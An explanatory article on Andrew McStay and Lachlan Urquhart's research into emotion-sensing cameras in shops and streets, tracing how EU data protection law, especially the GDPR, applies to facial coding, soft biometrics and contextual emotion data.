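# Andrew McStay and Lachlan Urquhart on EU data law and emotion sensing in public places

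## Emotion sensing in shops and streets, and the data law it met (2015–2019)

Emotional AI is technology that senses, infers or reacts to people's emotions from their faces, voices, bodies, words or behaviour. Around 2015, advertisers and retailers in Europe began to try it "out of home", the advertising trade's term for streets, stations, shops and other places people pass through. Andrew McStay and Lachlan Urquhart have since studied what EU data law requires of systems that infer emotions in such places, especially once those systems draw on the body and the surroundings as well as the face. They put this question most fully in *This time with feeling?* (McStay and Urquhart, 2019). McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University and directs the Emotional AI Lab there. His university profile page, *Andrew McStay*, also lists advice to the UK's data protection regulator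 in 2015 and a seat on the advisory board of a retail consortium's emotional AI project from 2016 to 2018. Urquhart, a member of the same lab, teaches technology law at the University of Edinburgh and holds law degrees and a doctorate in computer science.

### From a camera image to an emotion label

Most of the early systems analysed only the face, using facial coding software that classifies facial movements and labels them with emotions. Facial coding is based on the theory of basic emotions, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed from the early 1970s. They held that a few emotions are universal and that people everywhere recognise them from facial expressions. McStay (2016), in *Empathic media and advertising*, lists seven: joy, surprise, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and contempt. Ekman and Friesen also devised the Facial Action Coding System, which describes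 any expression by the muscle movements that make it up. If each emotion has its own expression, a machine that recognises the movements can identify the emotion, but many psychologists reject this inference from movement to emotion.

Lewinski, Trzaskowski and Luzak (2016) describe the technical steps in *Face and Emotion Recognition on Commercial Property under EU Data Protection Law*. A camera films whoever is in view, and an algorithm finds the faces. The software fits a model to each face to extract its features, then compresses the measurements into a smaller set of numbers. A neural network compares these numbers with a baseline computed from tens of thousands of hand-annotated images, and outputs a label such as "happy" or a score for each of several emotions. The operator can then count the labels, log them against a product or an advert, or use them to trigger something, such as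 a new picture on a screen.

The program can do all this in working memory without storing an image, much as a digital camera marks a smiling face on its display without saving a photograph. Recognising who somebody is does require storage, because the system must compare the new features with earlier ones. This difference matters a good deal for the law. Lewinski and his co-authors cite an average recognition rate of 88%, close to human performance, from Lewinski's earlier validation of FaceReader, a commercial program. That rate measures how well the program matched the labels on test pictures, not how well it detects what shoppers feel.

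### A billboard on Oxford Street and a shop in Tallinn

In July 2015 the advertising agency M&C Saatchi put a poster in a bus shelter on Oxford Street in London that changed its design in response to the faces of people looking at it. The announcement by the agency's partner Bauer Media Outdoor (2015), called Clear Channel UK in press coverage of the time, describes the method. The poster used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. The algorithm treated the advert's text, layout, font and image as "genes". A camera registered whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral. The algorithm dropped combinations that drew no response, recombined those that did, and changed a few elements at random to keep producing new variants. Joseph (2015), in *Rise of the machines*, adds that simply getting people to look also counted as a success. The trial moved to Clapham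 Common in August.

The poster advertised Bahio, a coffee brand that did not exist. David Cox, the agency's chief innovation officer, told Design Week, in *Death of the creative director?*, that Bahio was the most neutral and boring brand his team could think of. He told McStay that the agency used a fictional brand because it did not want to upset its clients by associating their brands with "spooky" advertising that records emotions. The two reasons are compatible, but the second suggests that the agency expected some people to mind, so McStay treats the campaign as a test of public reaction as well as of the technology.

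McStay (2015), in *Now advertising billboards can read your emotions ... and that's just the start*, at first judged the posters no threat to privacy because they stored no images and did not try to identify anyone. He thought phone apps that track their users were far worse. By late 2016 he had come to think that a test based on identity misses something. He had learned nothing new about what the posters collected, but his view of what privacy is for had changed.

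Realeyes, a London firm that sells facial coding, supplied software for a test at a branch of the retailer Mothercare in Tallinn, Estonia. PYMNTS's *Retailers Are Turning To Spy Tech To Boost Sales*, which relies on a report in the Telegraph, says that shoppers who came in smiling spent 33% more than those who did not. This is weak evidence that cheering customers up would raise sales, because people who arrive in a good mood, or who have already decided to buy, may both smile more and spend more.

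Boyden's *On the retail technology frontier* describes the same test and another in a Paris bookshop. There, software from the start-up Angus.ai monitored a live video feed and called an assistant whenever a customer seemed confused or dissatisfied. The bookshop's sales rose by a tenth over eight months, though neither account mentions a comparison shop. The bookshop test is legally more interesting because it singled out individual customers for help, whereas the reported Mothercare finding is a pattern across many shoppers.

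Vendors presented such products as harmless to privacy. Cloverleaf, a retail technology company, launched shelfPoint, a shelf display that classifies shoppers' expressions as they choose a product. It told Retail Dive at the launch that the display neither captured nor stored personal images or other personal data. But shoppers have no reason to question such a claim if they do not know about the camera. According to a Telegraph report cited by PYMNTS, an executive at Zebra Technologies described shop systems as designed to be "completely invisible" to shoppers.

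### McStay's interviews and the case for intimacy

McStay's 2016 paper is about the assurance that no personal data is involved. Between September 2015 and April 2016 he conducted about 90 interviews, each about an hour long, with people in emotion detection, data analytics, advertising, media and technology law, and European policymaking. He wrote the questions with the UK's data protection regulator, the advertising industry's self-regulatory committee, the campaign group Privacy International and M&C Saatchi. The agency's involvement is a little awkward because its own poster was his main case.

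All his commercial interviewees expected automated emotion detection to become important. The head of insight at the advertising group Havas wanted biometric data because she distrusted what people report in surveys. A manager at DataXu, a firm that combines data sources to target adverts, thought emotion data would be easy to add to such systems and the real obstacle was the lack of a common standard for trading it. Interviewees disagreed about using negative moods. The DataXu manager, speaking for himself, saw a massive opportunity and conceded that it was manipulative, "but that's advertising". Two interviewees at Ogilvy Change, a behavioural consultancy, warned against selling on the basis of somebody's negative mental state.

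McStay understood European data law to apply if anyone could identify a person from the data, if the system attached a code to a person, or if it singled a person out. Singling out means distinguishing someone from others so that they can be treated differently, even if nobody can connect the result to a name. He thought the Bahio poster met none of these conditions, and a senior European Commission official, speaking anonymously, broadly agreed. In the official's view, the system was legal without consent if it kept no picture of the face and nobody could link the information back to a person, directly or indirectly. The official also accepted that the drafters of the EU's new data protection regulation had not envisaged widespread facial coding by advertisers.

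The practising lawyers were less sure. Ashley Roughton, a partner at the firm Nabarro, held that consent is always necessary because identification is always possible. If only one person waits at the bus stop all day, the day's "aggregate" data is about that person. Timothy Pitt-Payne, a barrister specialising in data protection, accepted that the poster probably singled nobody out but found retail a harder case, since shop systems also register traits such as gender and react to each person in turn. Daniel Tench of the firm Olswang looked outside data law. English courts had upheld privacy claims over photographs of J.K. Rowling's and Paul Weller's children taken in public places, where the complaint was intrusion. In a 2015 case against Google, they had also accepted distress as a harm without any financial loss. Someone aggrieved by an emotion-reading billboard might bring a similar claim,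 though no court had yet heard one.

McStay based his proposal on these answers. Data about emotions may not identify anyone, but it is intimate because emotional life is central to being a person. He argued that privacy protection should therefore take account of intimacy as well as identity. He added that emotion data may give advertisers influence over people, and that a passer-by gets little in return, unlike the reader of a free website. Half the respondents to a UK survey he commissioned objected to the practice in any form.

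The proposal was legally modest. He asked regulators to watch the field, and trade bodies to consider meaningful consent even where nobody can link the data to a person, though he admitted that voluntary codes have no real means of enforcement. He did not ask for a new legal class of data, since he saw no prospect that legislators would reopen the foundations of data protection. Drawing on Pitt-Payne, he also raised a difficulty that he did not settle. Street fundraisers and sales assistants read strangers' faces all day to decide whom to approach, and nobody thinks they need permission. Anyone defending an intimacy principle would have to explain what changes when a machine does the reading. Scale, concealment and record-keeping are plausible answers, but the line would fall in a different place for each.

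### Shop cameras before the GDPR

A few months earlier, Lewinski and colleagues had examined the same problem from the retailer's side, asking how a shop could lawfully use face and emotion recognition under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the EU law then in force. On one point they were stricter than McStay's Commission official. They argued that a shop that analyses video at once and then deletes it has still processed it, because collection alone counts as processing. If the footage allowed somebody to identify a customer, the retailer had handled personal data, however briefly, and owed that customer an explanation of who was collecting it and why.

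McStay and Urquhart give two answers on whether the emotion label is itself personal data. They conclude that nobody can use these systems without processing personal data. Earlier in the article, however, they write that registering emotions should probably fall outside the definition, unless the shop can link the record to an individual. The two positions are consistent only if one distinguishes the image from the label. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data regulators that issued non-binding opinions on the Directive, had made much the same distinction in 2012. It said that a template used only to sort people, for example into male and female, would not generally be personal data, provided that nobody associated it with a person's record, profile or original image.

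McStay and Urquhart argue, unpersuasively, that emotions are safe because facial expressions combine in too many ways over time for identification to be feasible. A record with many possible values is usually easier to trace to one person, and they concede that stored patterns of expression might one day be used to verify identity.

A retailer who does process personal data needs a legal ground for it, and two were realistic: the customer's consent, or the retailer's own legitimate interests, weighed against the customer's. Lewinski and colleagues considered the wish to sell more goods legitimate but not very compelling, and doubted that it could outweigh a shopper's interest in not being monitored. They left some room for systems that inform people and anonymise the data immediately. Otherwise they recommended consent. A retailer can ask for it through a screen that talks to the customer,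 but they found it difficult to suggest how a retailer might obtain valid consent for a camera hidden in an advertising panel. For whole shops they proposed members-only stores, or a gate that opens once the visitor has watched a one-minute video and pressed "I agree". These proposals are hard to reconcile with their own observation that people who must consent in order to enter a shop may have no real choice.

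### What the GDPR covers

On 25 May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive. Four of its provisions matter for emotion sensing.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Singling somebody out is one way of identifying them.

Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly than everyday usage does. It covers personal data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A facial template that can pick one customer out of thousands therefore qualifies, while a label such as "smiling" does not qualify on its own.

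Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. These categories include data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions, as well as biometric data processed to identify somebody uniquely. The obvious exception for a shop is explicit consent, though there are others. Emotions are not on the list, so an emotion label could come under Article 9 only indirectly, for example if the operator used it to infer a medical condition.

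Article 6 applies to all personal data, sensitive or not, and requires one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override. For advertisers and shops, the realistic options are still consent and legitimate interests. The GDPR tightened consent, which now requires a statement or a clear affirmative act. Lewinski and colleagues had thought that a shopper who walked past a large, obvious sign might be taken to consent, but that argument became much harder to make after 2018.

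The word "emotion" does not appear in the GDPR, which McStay (2020) calls odd in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*. McStay notes that the Commission's 2017 proposal for an ePrivacy Regulation, a companion law on the confidentiality of electronic communications, classed emotions as highly sensitive, but only in a recital and not in the articles. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties. The regulation would have dealt mainly with messages and devices, and hardly at all with a camera above a shelf. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between Parliament and Council.

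A supermarket might put a screen at the end of an aisle, with a small camera in its frame. When somebody walks past, the software finds the face, labels the person as pleased or displeased with the advert, and deletes the image at once. The shop keeps only the labels, with no name, customer number or facial template. By the Commission official's reasoning, this involves no personal data and the supermarket may do as it likes. By Lewinski and colleagues' reasoning, the supermarket may have processed personal data in the instant before deletion, and if so would need a lawful basis for it. If the screen switches to another advert while the displeased shopper is still there, Pitt-Payne's point about singling out also applies.

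## The 2019 argument that better emotion sensing needs more personal data

A supermarket screen that deletes each image at once collects so little data that the GDPR may barely apply to it, but this also makes its labels a poor guide to what shoppers feel. McStay and Urquhart made this connection in *This time with feeling?* (First Monday, October 2019). They argued that attempts to fix facial coding would need more data about people's bodies and circumstances, and asked what that would mean for law and privacy outside the home.

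The steps of the argument appear in the paper's abstract, in notices McStay and Urquhart wrote when it came out, and in McStay's article of the following year. In *This time with feeling, the failure of facial coding and what next*, McStay partly welcomed the growing mistrust of facial coding, which many people were by then calling pseudoscience. But he worried that few of them had considered how industry would respond.

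### Inferring anger from a scowl

In July 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces and emotion that collected the evidence against facial coding. The review questioned the science behind universal expressions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, summarised it as finding insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces.

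McStay says the main problem is reverse inference, or treating an expression as proof of an emotion that sometimes causes it. Angry people may often scowl, but that does not mean people who scowl are usually angry. They may be concentrating or struggling to read a price.

The error can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 shoppers pass a screen in an aisle, that 10 of them are annoyed, and that 3 of those 10 scowl. Of the other 90, 9 scowl for some other reason. Software that detects every scowl correctly and treats it as annoyance will label 12 people as annoyed and be right about 3 of them, or 25%. In a checkout queue that has not moved for ten minutes, suppose that 50 of every 100 shoppers are annoyed. If people scowl at the same rates as before, 15 annoyed shoppers and 5 others will scowl, and the same camera and software will be right 75% of the time. A system that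 took account of the queue could give a scowl more weight there and less in the aisle.

Commercial products also make mistakes at the earlier stage of classifying the expression. Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, cite a comparison in which eight commercial classifiers had accuracy rates between 48% and 62%. The programs did consistently worse on spontaneous expressions, which are the kind shoppers make, than on posed ones.

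### Appraisal theory and the data it requires

Appraisal theory, which psychologists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer developed, explains emotion by how a person judges an event. The person assesses whether it is unexpected, whether it helps or hinders what they want, who caused it, and whether they can cope with it. Two shoppers may find the same cereal out of stock. One doesn't care, while the other promised it to a child and blames the shop. Their faces may look alike, so a machine would need some evidence of what each shopper wanted and what had happened to them before to tell their emotions apart.

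According to the abstract of *This time with feeling?*, research and industry were both losing confidence in basic emotions and turning to appraisal. McStay and Urquhart thought that this "inevitably entails" using data about a person's physiological and experiential context and about factors outside the person. They list bodily signals including heart rate, skin conductivity, respiration, muscle activity and body temperature. More accurate systems would thus be more intrusive. In Horizon CDT's *Research Update Summer/Autumn 2019*, a newsletter from a doctoral training centre, Urquhart added that emotional AI might become a layer within smart city infrastructure. Much of the contextual data could then come from sensors that a city had already installed for other reasons.

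"Inevitably" is too strong. Some context isn't about any particular person, and in the invented example the length of a queue was enough to triple the label's accuracy. A firm can also abandon a method, as HireVue, which sold automated assessments of video job interviews, did when it stopped analysing applicants' facial expressions. Another option is to draw more modest conclusions from the data. Seth Grimes, a consultant whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed for their later work on drivers, *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (2022), suggested looking at changes in a measurement over time instead of its absolute value. That requires a longer record of each person, though, so it may not be less intrusive.

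The case against basic emotions also doesn't prove that appraisal-based systems would work. Barrett defends a different theory, in which the brain constructs emotions from past experience and the present situation. Häuselmann and colleagues report doubts about the accuracy of emotion inferences from physiological data and from speech, and note that background noise and audio compression make speech analysis considerably worse. McStay and Urquhart worried in 2019 about a trade of privacy for accuracy, but people might give up the privacy and get very little accuracy.

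### How far industry followed

Industry did widen the range of signals it used. In *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' data regulator, lists voice, text, health data from sensors, and blood flow patterns inferred from the image as sources that can make facial analysis more accurate. Blood flow matters for public places because a camera can pick it up from people who aren't wearing a sensor. Gawain Morrison, founder of the emotion-sensing firm Sensum, told McStay and Urquhart in 2020 that a decade of work had made it possible to classify human states from several streams of data at once.

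There is less evidence that companies changed their theory of emotion. Häuselmann and colleagues found in 2023 that most modern systems still seemed to use the basic emotions or a variation on them. Their examples are Amazon's Halo wristband, a voice assistant patented by Spotify, and an Amazon patent for having Alexa recognise a user's emotional state. Patents are weak evidence of use, and Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023. But the examples suggest that developers collected new signals and kept sorting them into the old categories. This is more intrusive than facial coding, but it is not strictly appraisal-based.

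More recent systems complicate the prediction. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) describes approaches that avoid labelling emotions, including systems whose empathy is incidental to how they work. For example, a chatbot might soften its reply to a distressed message without producing the label "sad". Such a system relies heavily on context, as McStay and Urquhart expected, but it gets that context from the user's own words and may not need a heart-rate sensor. These examples all come from wristbands, voice assistants and conversational software, so they lend some support to the 2019 prediction about emotional AI in general, but much less to the one about shops and streets.

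### The shop screen with context added

More data makes it easier to identify the person it describes. McStay quotes a 2015 opinion in which the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that combining supposedly anonymous data with other datasets makes it ever easier to infer a person's identity. The invented example of the supermarket screen can show where this begins to matter. The analysis of it here applies the text of the GDPR and does not come from McStay and Urquhart's paper.

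Suppose the shop adds a location and a time to its label, so the record reads "displeased, aisle 6, 17:42". Neither addition describes a person, but if the shop also keeps ordinary security footage, its staff can look up who was standing in aisle 6 at 17:42. Recital 26 of the GDPR treats people as identifiable if somebody could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, so whether the customer is identifiable depends on what else the shop holds and how easily it could make the match. In a busy shop, rounding the time to the nearest hour might be enough to prevent a match.

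Next the shop starts measuring dwell time. To record that somebody stood in front of the cereal for 40 seconds, the software must follow the same shopper from one video frame to the next, usually by assigning a temporary number. For those 40 seconds the shop can distinguish that shopper from everyone else, which looks like singling out even if the advert stays the same. This is arguable, because the shop could reply that the number disappears when the shopper walks away and that nobody could find the same person again.

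A phone signal removes most of the doubt about whether the data is personal. If the shop records an identifier from the phone's wifi or Bluetooth, it can recognise the phone on the next visit and build a history of the shopper's emotions, such as displeased on Tuesday and pleased on Friday. The GDPR's definition of personal data mentions online identifiers, and its recitals extend these to identifiers that devices provide. Many phones now change the identifier they broadcast, which defeats simple tracking, but a shopper who logs in to the shop's wifi or opens its app may restore the link. Once linked to an identifier, the emotion label is also personal data, because it relates to someone the shop can single out.

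Linking the phone to a loyalty account adds a name and perhaps years of purchases. It also connects that name to every label the shop has already stored for the phone. Finally, the shop could add heart rate, measured by the camera or by a watch that shares data with the shop's app.

The shop needs a lawful basis once the data are personal, which happens with the phone signal at the latest and possibly with the timestamp. Its interest in selling more is unlikely to outweigh customers' interest in not having their moods tracked across visits. If the shop relies on legitimate interests anyway, customers may object under Article 21, and the shop must then stop any processing for direct marketing. Consent to a loyalty scheme would not cover emotion analysis, so the shop would have to ask for that separately.

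The shop must also tell customers what it is doing and why. Häuselmann and colleagues see a loophole here, because when software infers the emotion, the operator has to disclose the purpose and the category of data but need not volunteer which emotion it detected. They cite Rosalind Picard, who founded the field of affective computing and holds that people should know which emotion the machine has detected. Article 15 makes the loophole smaller than they suggest, since it entitles customers to a copy of their personal data, which should include the emotion labels, though few customers will ask for labels they do not know exist.

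The GDPR limits the purposes for which the shop can use data it already has. If it collected purchase histories to award discounts, using them to interpret a frown is a new purpose. The shop would have to show that the new use is compatible with the old one, or get consent.

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, but it also bars the shop from collecting more than its purpose requires, and these two principles appear to conflict here. A vendor could cite accuracy to justify adding heart rates and purchase histories. However, Häuselmann and colleagues note that, for the EU's Court of Justice, how precise the data must be depends on the purpose of the processing. A shop choosing between two cereal adverts does not need to be certain of anybody's mood, so the accuracy principle does little to justify measuring heart rates.

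Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and specifically mentions large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas. A chain with hundreds of these screens would almost certainly need one, while a single shop could more easily argue that it doesn't. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the shop must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

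Finally, Article 25 requires data protection by design, so the shop must build safeguards into the system. It could process the video inside the screen, round the times, discard the temporary numbers and keep the labels out of loyalty accounts. Except for local processing, each measure also removes some of the context that was supposed to make the labels more accurate.

### Whether emotion data are special category data

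If the data also fall under Article 9, the shop will in practice need explicit consent. For Häuselmann and colleagues, whether Article 9 applies depends on the type of sensor. They classify heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance as health data, because recital 35 of the GDPR extends that category to information about a person's physiological state. Facial expressions, gestures, voices and text fall outside Article 9, in their view, even when the software measures a face much as a face recognition system would, because the operator is not using the measurements to identify anyone. In one of their examples, a job applicant gives a name at the start of a video interview, and the software then analyses the applicant's face to detect emotion, not to identify the applicant. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* notes that the GDPR's narrow definition of biometric data was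 largely adequate while governance mainly concerned facial recognition in surveillance cameras and fingerprint readers in phones.

On this reading, a pulse that the shop's camera estimates from a shopper's skin is special category data, but the scowl in the same video is not. This complicates the 2019 argument, because stricter rules apply to the more invasive bodily signals. An operator who wanted to avoid Article 9 would leave out the pulse and add other context, such as dwell time and purchases. The combined data could still reveal a lot about a person.

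Both parts of this classification can be challenged. The GDPR defines health data as data that reveal information about a person's health status, and a single pulse reading of 85 taken beside the cereal reveals very little about it. A recital can help interpret that definition but cannot widen it, so a court might want a longer series of readings or an abnormal result.

Häuselmann and colleagues say that emotion labels never count as special category data, whichever method produced them. Yet they also warn that emotion data can reveal a mood disorder, and the GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party warned, in a passage McStay quotes, that systems which secretly collect information about emotional states can reveal health information. In 2022 the Court of Justice took a broad view of such indirect disclosure, in a case where published details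 about a person's partner could reveal sexual orientation. Two years of emotion labels in a loyalty account might fall under Article 9, even though a single "displeased" would not.

McStay gave a different argument for applying Article 9. He reasoned that if regulators presume large combined datasets to be personal, emotion data in them must also be sensitive, because they could involve identifying biometrics. He acknowledged that the presumption was opinion, not law. The inference that the data are sensitive is also doubtful, because the article's rule on biometrics depends on the operator's purpose, and the possibility of identification is not enough. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy specialist whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed in 2020, put emotions in the same class as health information and wanted the strongest possible protection for both. Her view is better understood as a case for changing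 the law than as a description of it.

### The Budapest Bank decision

Regulators can act against emotion analysis without settling this dispute. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, over software that analysed recordings of customer service calls. The software searched for keywords and signs of the caller's emotional state, then ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back first. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed them against its customers' rights or adequately told callers about the analysis.

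These duties apply to all personal data, and the same complaints would apply to a supermarket that attached emotion labels to loyalty accounts. But the bank's customers were already identifiable from its records, so the authority did not have to decide whether the GDPR applied. A regulator would have to decide that first for a screen that keeps only anonymous labels.

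## The gap for emotion data that identifies nobody, and the proposed remedies (2020–2026)

McStay took up that undecided case in his solo 2020 paper on soft biometrics. He cited his and Urquhart's argument that better emotion sensing needs more data, but took vendors at their word that their systems identify nobody and asked whether a privacy problem remained. He concluded that one did and that European law had no remedy for it.

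### Soft biometrics and the commuters at one station

Soft biometrics are bodily traits or signals that describe or sort people without identifying them, such as apparent age or a smile. In McStay's account, an emotion label that nobody can use to single a person out is soft and falls outside the GDPR, however intimate it is. Once someone can use it that way, he says, it becomes "hard" biometric data. But data that singles a person out is not always biometric. A mood linked to a phone's wifi identifier is personal data but not biometric data, because the identification came from the phone and not from the face.

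Häuselmann and colleagues found the same gap in 2023. Their example is a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that showed adverts based on the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it.

One of McStay's two reasons for calling this a harm is dignity. He borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi the point that "my" in "my data" does not mean what it means in "my car", because intimate information is part of who a person is. On this view, somebody who measures people's feelings to influence them without their noticing has used something that was not theirs to use, even if they don't know the people's names. McStay also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orla Lynskey. Data protection law barely covers an intrusive strip-search, whereas the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights plainly does. The example shows that a serious intrusion need not involve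 data, but not that a camera above a cereal shelf is a serious intrusion.

McStay's other reason is that groups have privacy too. Floridi compares most people to sardines. Fishermen try to catch the shoal rather than any one sardine, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal. McStay applies this to people who pass through the same commuter station every day. Sensors there could build a profile of how the station's passengers react, and advertisers could then treat them differently from passengers elsewhere in the city. No passenger has any control over this, and the law on personal data may never apply. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2021 paper on facial emotion recognition mentions advertising signs at a railway station as a possible use. It also warns of false inferences about people who merely belong to a group that shares an emotion.

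The station example is weaker than it looks, because advertisers have long used census figures and sales data to choose posters by neighbourhood, and few people think this wrongs the neighbourhood. McStay could answer that the station's profile is built from readings of passengers' bodies, but that repeats the dignity argument. Without that argument, he would need to point to another harm, such as higher prices or adverts timed for when passengers are feeling low.

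### Interviews, a workshop and a survey

McStay conducted 108 interviews between 2015 and 2017, and 33 interviewees discussed systems that identify nobody. Of these 33, 21 worked in industry, six for digital rights groups, and six in law, policy or self-regulation. He found what he calls a weak consensus among companies and campaigners, who both wanted people to have control over emotion sensing, though for different reasons. Someone at a global technology firm told him that clients had held back because they feared bad publicity. No company asked for more legislation, but several complained that there were no clear rules.

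The campaigners were milder than he had expected. Gus Hosein of Privacy International, speaking for himself, said that a system using no personal data was "still taking something from me", but he saw benefits in the technology if people had a say over the outcome. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also speaking personally, did not mind a phone that noticed his anger and calmed him down, provided he knew about it. He worried more about police forces and divorce courts getting such data.

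Advertisers and retailers did not share the consensus. Few of them were uneasy about detecting emotions in public places if the data were not legally personal, and Realeyes saw no problem with its test at Mothercare. McStay reports this, but it weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges, because these businesses would put the cameras in shops and stations. Much of the agreement he found was among people who make headsets, games and phone apps, where users can opt in by pressing a button.

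In September 2016 McStay also brought together 21 people at Digital Catapult, a technology centre in London, to write rules for using data about emotions. Ten came from the technology industry and three from security companies. The others included staff from the UK's data protection regulator and the advertising industry's self-regulator. They agreed that companies should put people in control, use emotion data only in proportion to the goal, and place users' benefit above commercial gain. They also agreed that companies should not operate covertly, whether or not a system identifies anyone. That last rule would forbid the "completely invisible" shop systems that one vendor had described, and the rule on commercial gain would be hard to reconcile with most advertising. But the rules were not binding, and McStay himself condensed the groups' lists into the statements that the participants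 debated.

His survey is older still. The polling company ICM Unlimited put five questions to 2,068 people in the UK in November 2015, about social media images, outdoor adverts, games, films and voice search. Averaged over the five, 50.6% rejected emotion detection in any form, 30.7% accepted it if the data were anonymous, 8.3% accepted it even if the data were linked to them, and 10.4% did not know. Gender, class and region made little difference, but McStay found a wide gap between age groups:

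| Answer (%) | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not OK | 31.4 | 38.7 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| OK if anonymous | 43.1 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| OK if identifiable | 13.7 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Don't know | 11.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

Most of the young people who accepted emotion detection did so only if it was anonymous. McStay expected opposition to fade as this generation grew older. A single survey cannot support that forecast because it cannot distinguish views that a generation keeps from views that change with age. The youngest respondents are now between 29 and 35, and researchers could survey them again.

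The figures are best read as a record of opinion in 2015. Respondents answered online, with no explanation beyond the question, and most had probably never encountered the products. The averages combine answers about games that people choose to play with answers about billboards they cannot avoid, although McStay reports that answers varied little between the technologies. His group's more recent research, listed on the Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs* page, covers recommender systems (2023), manipulation (2024) and teenagers' AI companions (2026), so it does not replace the 2015 answers on outdoor advertising.

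### Consent, national law and protection for groups

Opt-in consent had the widest support of any remedy in the interviews, and it would suit a headset or an app. In a station, however, the camera's operator would need to know who had opted in before analysing anybody. If the operator used face recognition for this, it would have to store templates of everyone who agreed and scan everyone who did not, so a system designed to identify nobody would start identifying people. A button beside the screen or a separate lane for volunteers would avoid this, but would leave the advertiser with a small and unusual sample. Consent also fits badly with the argument about groups, because if half the passengers at a station agree, their data may be enough to profile the other half.

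McStay also suggested that governments fill this gap using Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states set further conditions or limits on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data. But the GDPR defines all three as kinds of personal data. If a screen's labels do not relate to an identifiable person, they are not biometric data under the GDPR, and governments cannot use Article 9(4) to regulate them.

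Article 9(4) mentions biometric data without repeating the requirement of unique identification, which *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022) treats as a loophole in Article 9. A member state could therefore argue that it may restrict face measurements precise enough to identify a shopper, even if the shop uses them only to guess her mood. It could argue the same for pulse readings, if they count as health data. Such rules would improve protection for personal data that Article 9 now leaves out, but they would not cover the anonymous screen.

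A government does not need authority under the GDPR to regulate data that are not personal. It could pass an ordinary law against emotion-sensing cameras in stations, provided the law did not conflict with other EU rules. However, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that the draft Act might stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI use, though they found the extent of this unclear. The UK, where McStay ran his survey, had already left the EU when his paper appeared.

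Of his proposals, protection for groups would best match the harm he describes, but it is the least developed. He quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's suggestion that somebody make an educated guess about what a group would want if it could meet and decide. The survey suggests this would be hard, because a guess on behalf of students might allow anonymous sensing in a station, a guess on behalf of pensioners would forbid it, and real stations serve both. Legislators would also have to decide who may complain. The GDPR allows organisations to act for people whose data protection rights an operator has infringed, but this does not help passengers who have no such rights. A ban on emotion sensing in certain places would protect groups without anybody having to define them.

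Technical standards can cover data that identify nobody, which the GDPR does not, but they are voluntary, so a shop can legally ignore them. In 2024 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on the ethics of "emulated empathy". In 2026 it added a recommended practice for AI companions built on general-purpose models, from a working group that McStay chaired.

### Whether a momentary image is personal data

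All of this assumes that the vendors are right and the system handles no personal data. Many lawyers disagree. They argue, as Lewinski and colleagues did before the GDPR, that a shop processes a face even if it deletes the image at once. *Don't be so emotional*, an article from BvD, the German association of data protection officers, adds that data is personal if the operator could identify the person, even if it never does.

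Vendors can fairly reply to that last point that if the image exists for a fraction of a second inside a sealed device, nobody is reasonably likely to use it to identify anyone. George, Reutimann and Tamò-Larrieux took a similar view in *GDPR bypass by design* (2019). Purtova's *From knowing by name to targeting* (2022) quotes a passage in which they held that such data relate to an identifiable person only if someone stores them to create profiles that raise a real risk of matching the data to the person again.

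In *Facial Detection and Smart Billboards* (2020), Davis avoided the problem by relying on the word "identified" in the definition of personal data instead of "identifiable". If picking out a passer-by counts as identifying her, it doesn't matter whether the billboard could identify her later. He concluded that smart billboards process personal data.

Purtova developed this approach by distinguishing several kinds of identification. She uses "targeting" to mean selecting one individual from a group, at a single moment, as the object of attention or treatment. She argues that this is identification even if the operator never learns the person's name or meets them again. "Classification" only assigns someone to a category, and it identifies a person only if nobody else present fits that category. For example, "red-haired" may identify one person in a classroom but not in a country.

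Under this scheme, if the basic supermarket screen switches adverts because the shopper in front of it looks displeased, it has selected her for different treatment, and for that moment the shop is processing her personal data. If it only adds one to a count of displeased faces, the result looks like classification, which identifies her only when the aisle is otherwise empty. But Purtova would probably see targeting here too. She says that the software in a Google plan to sort web users into interest groups must first analyse each person individually, and that this step is already targeting. The same could be said of software that measures each face before counting it.

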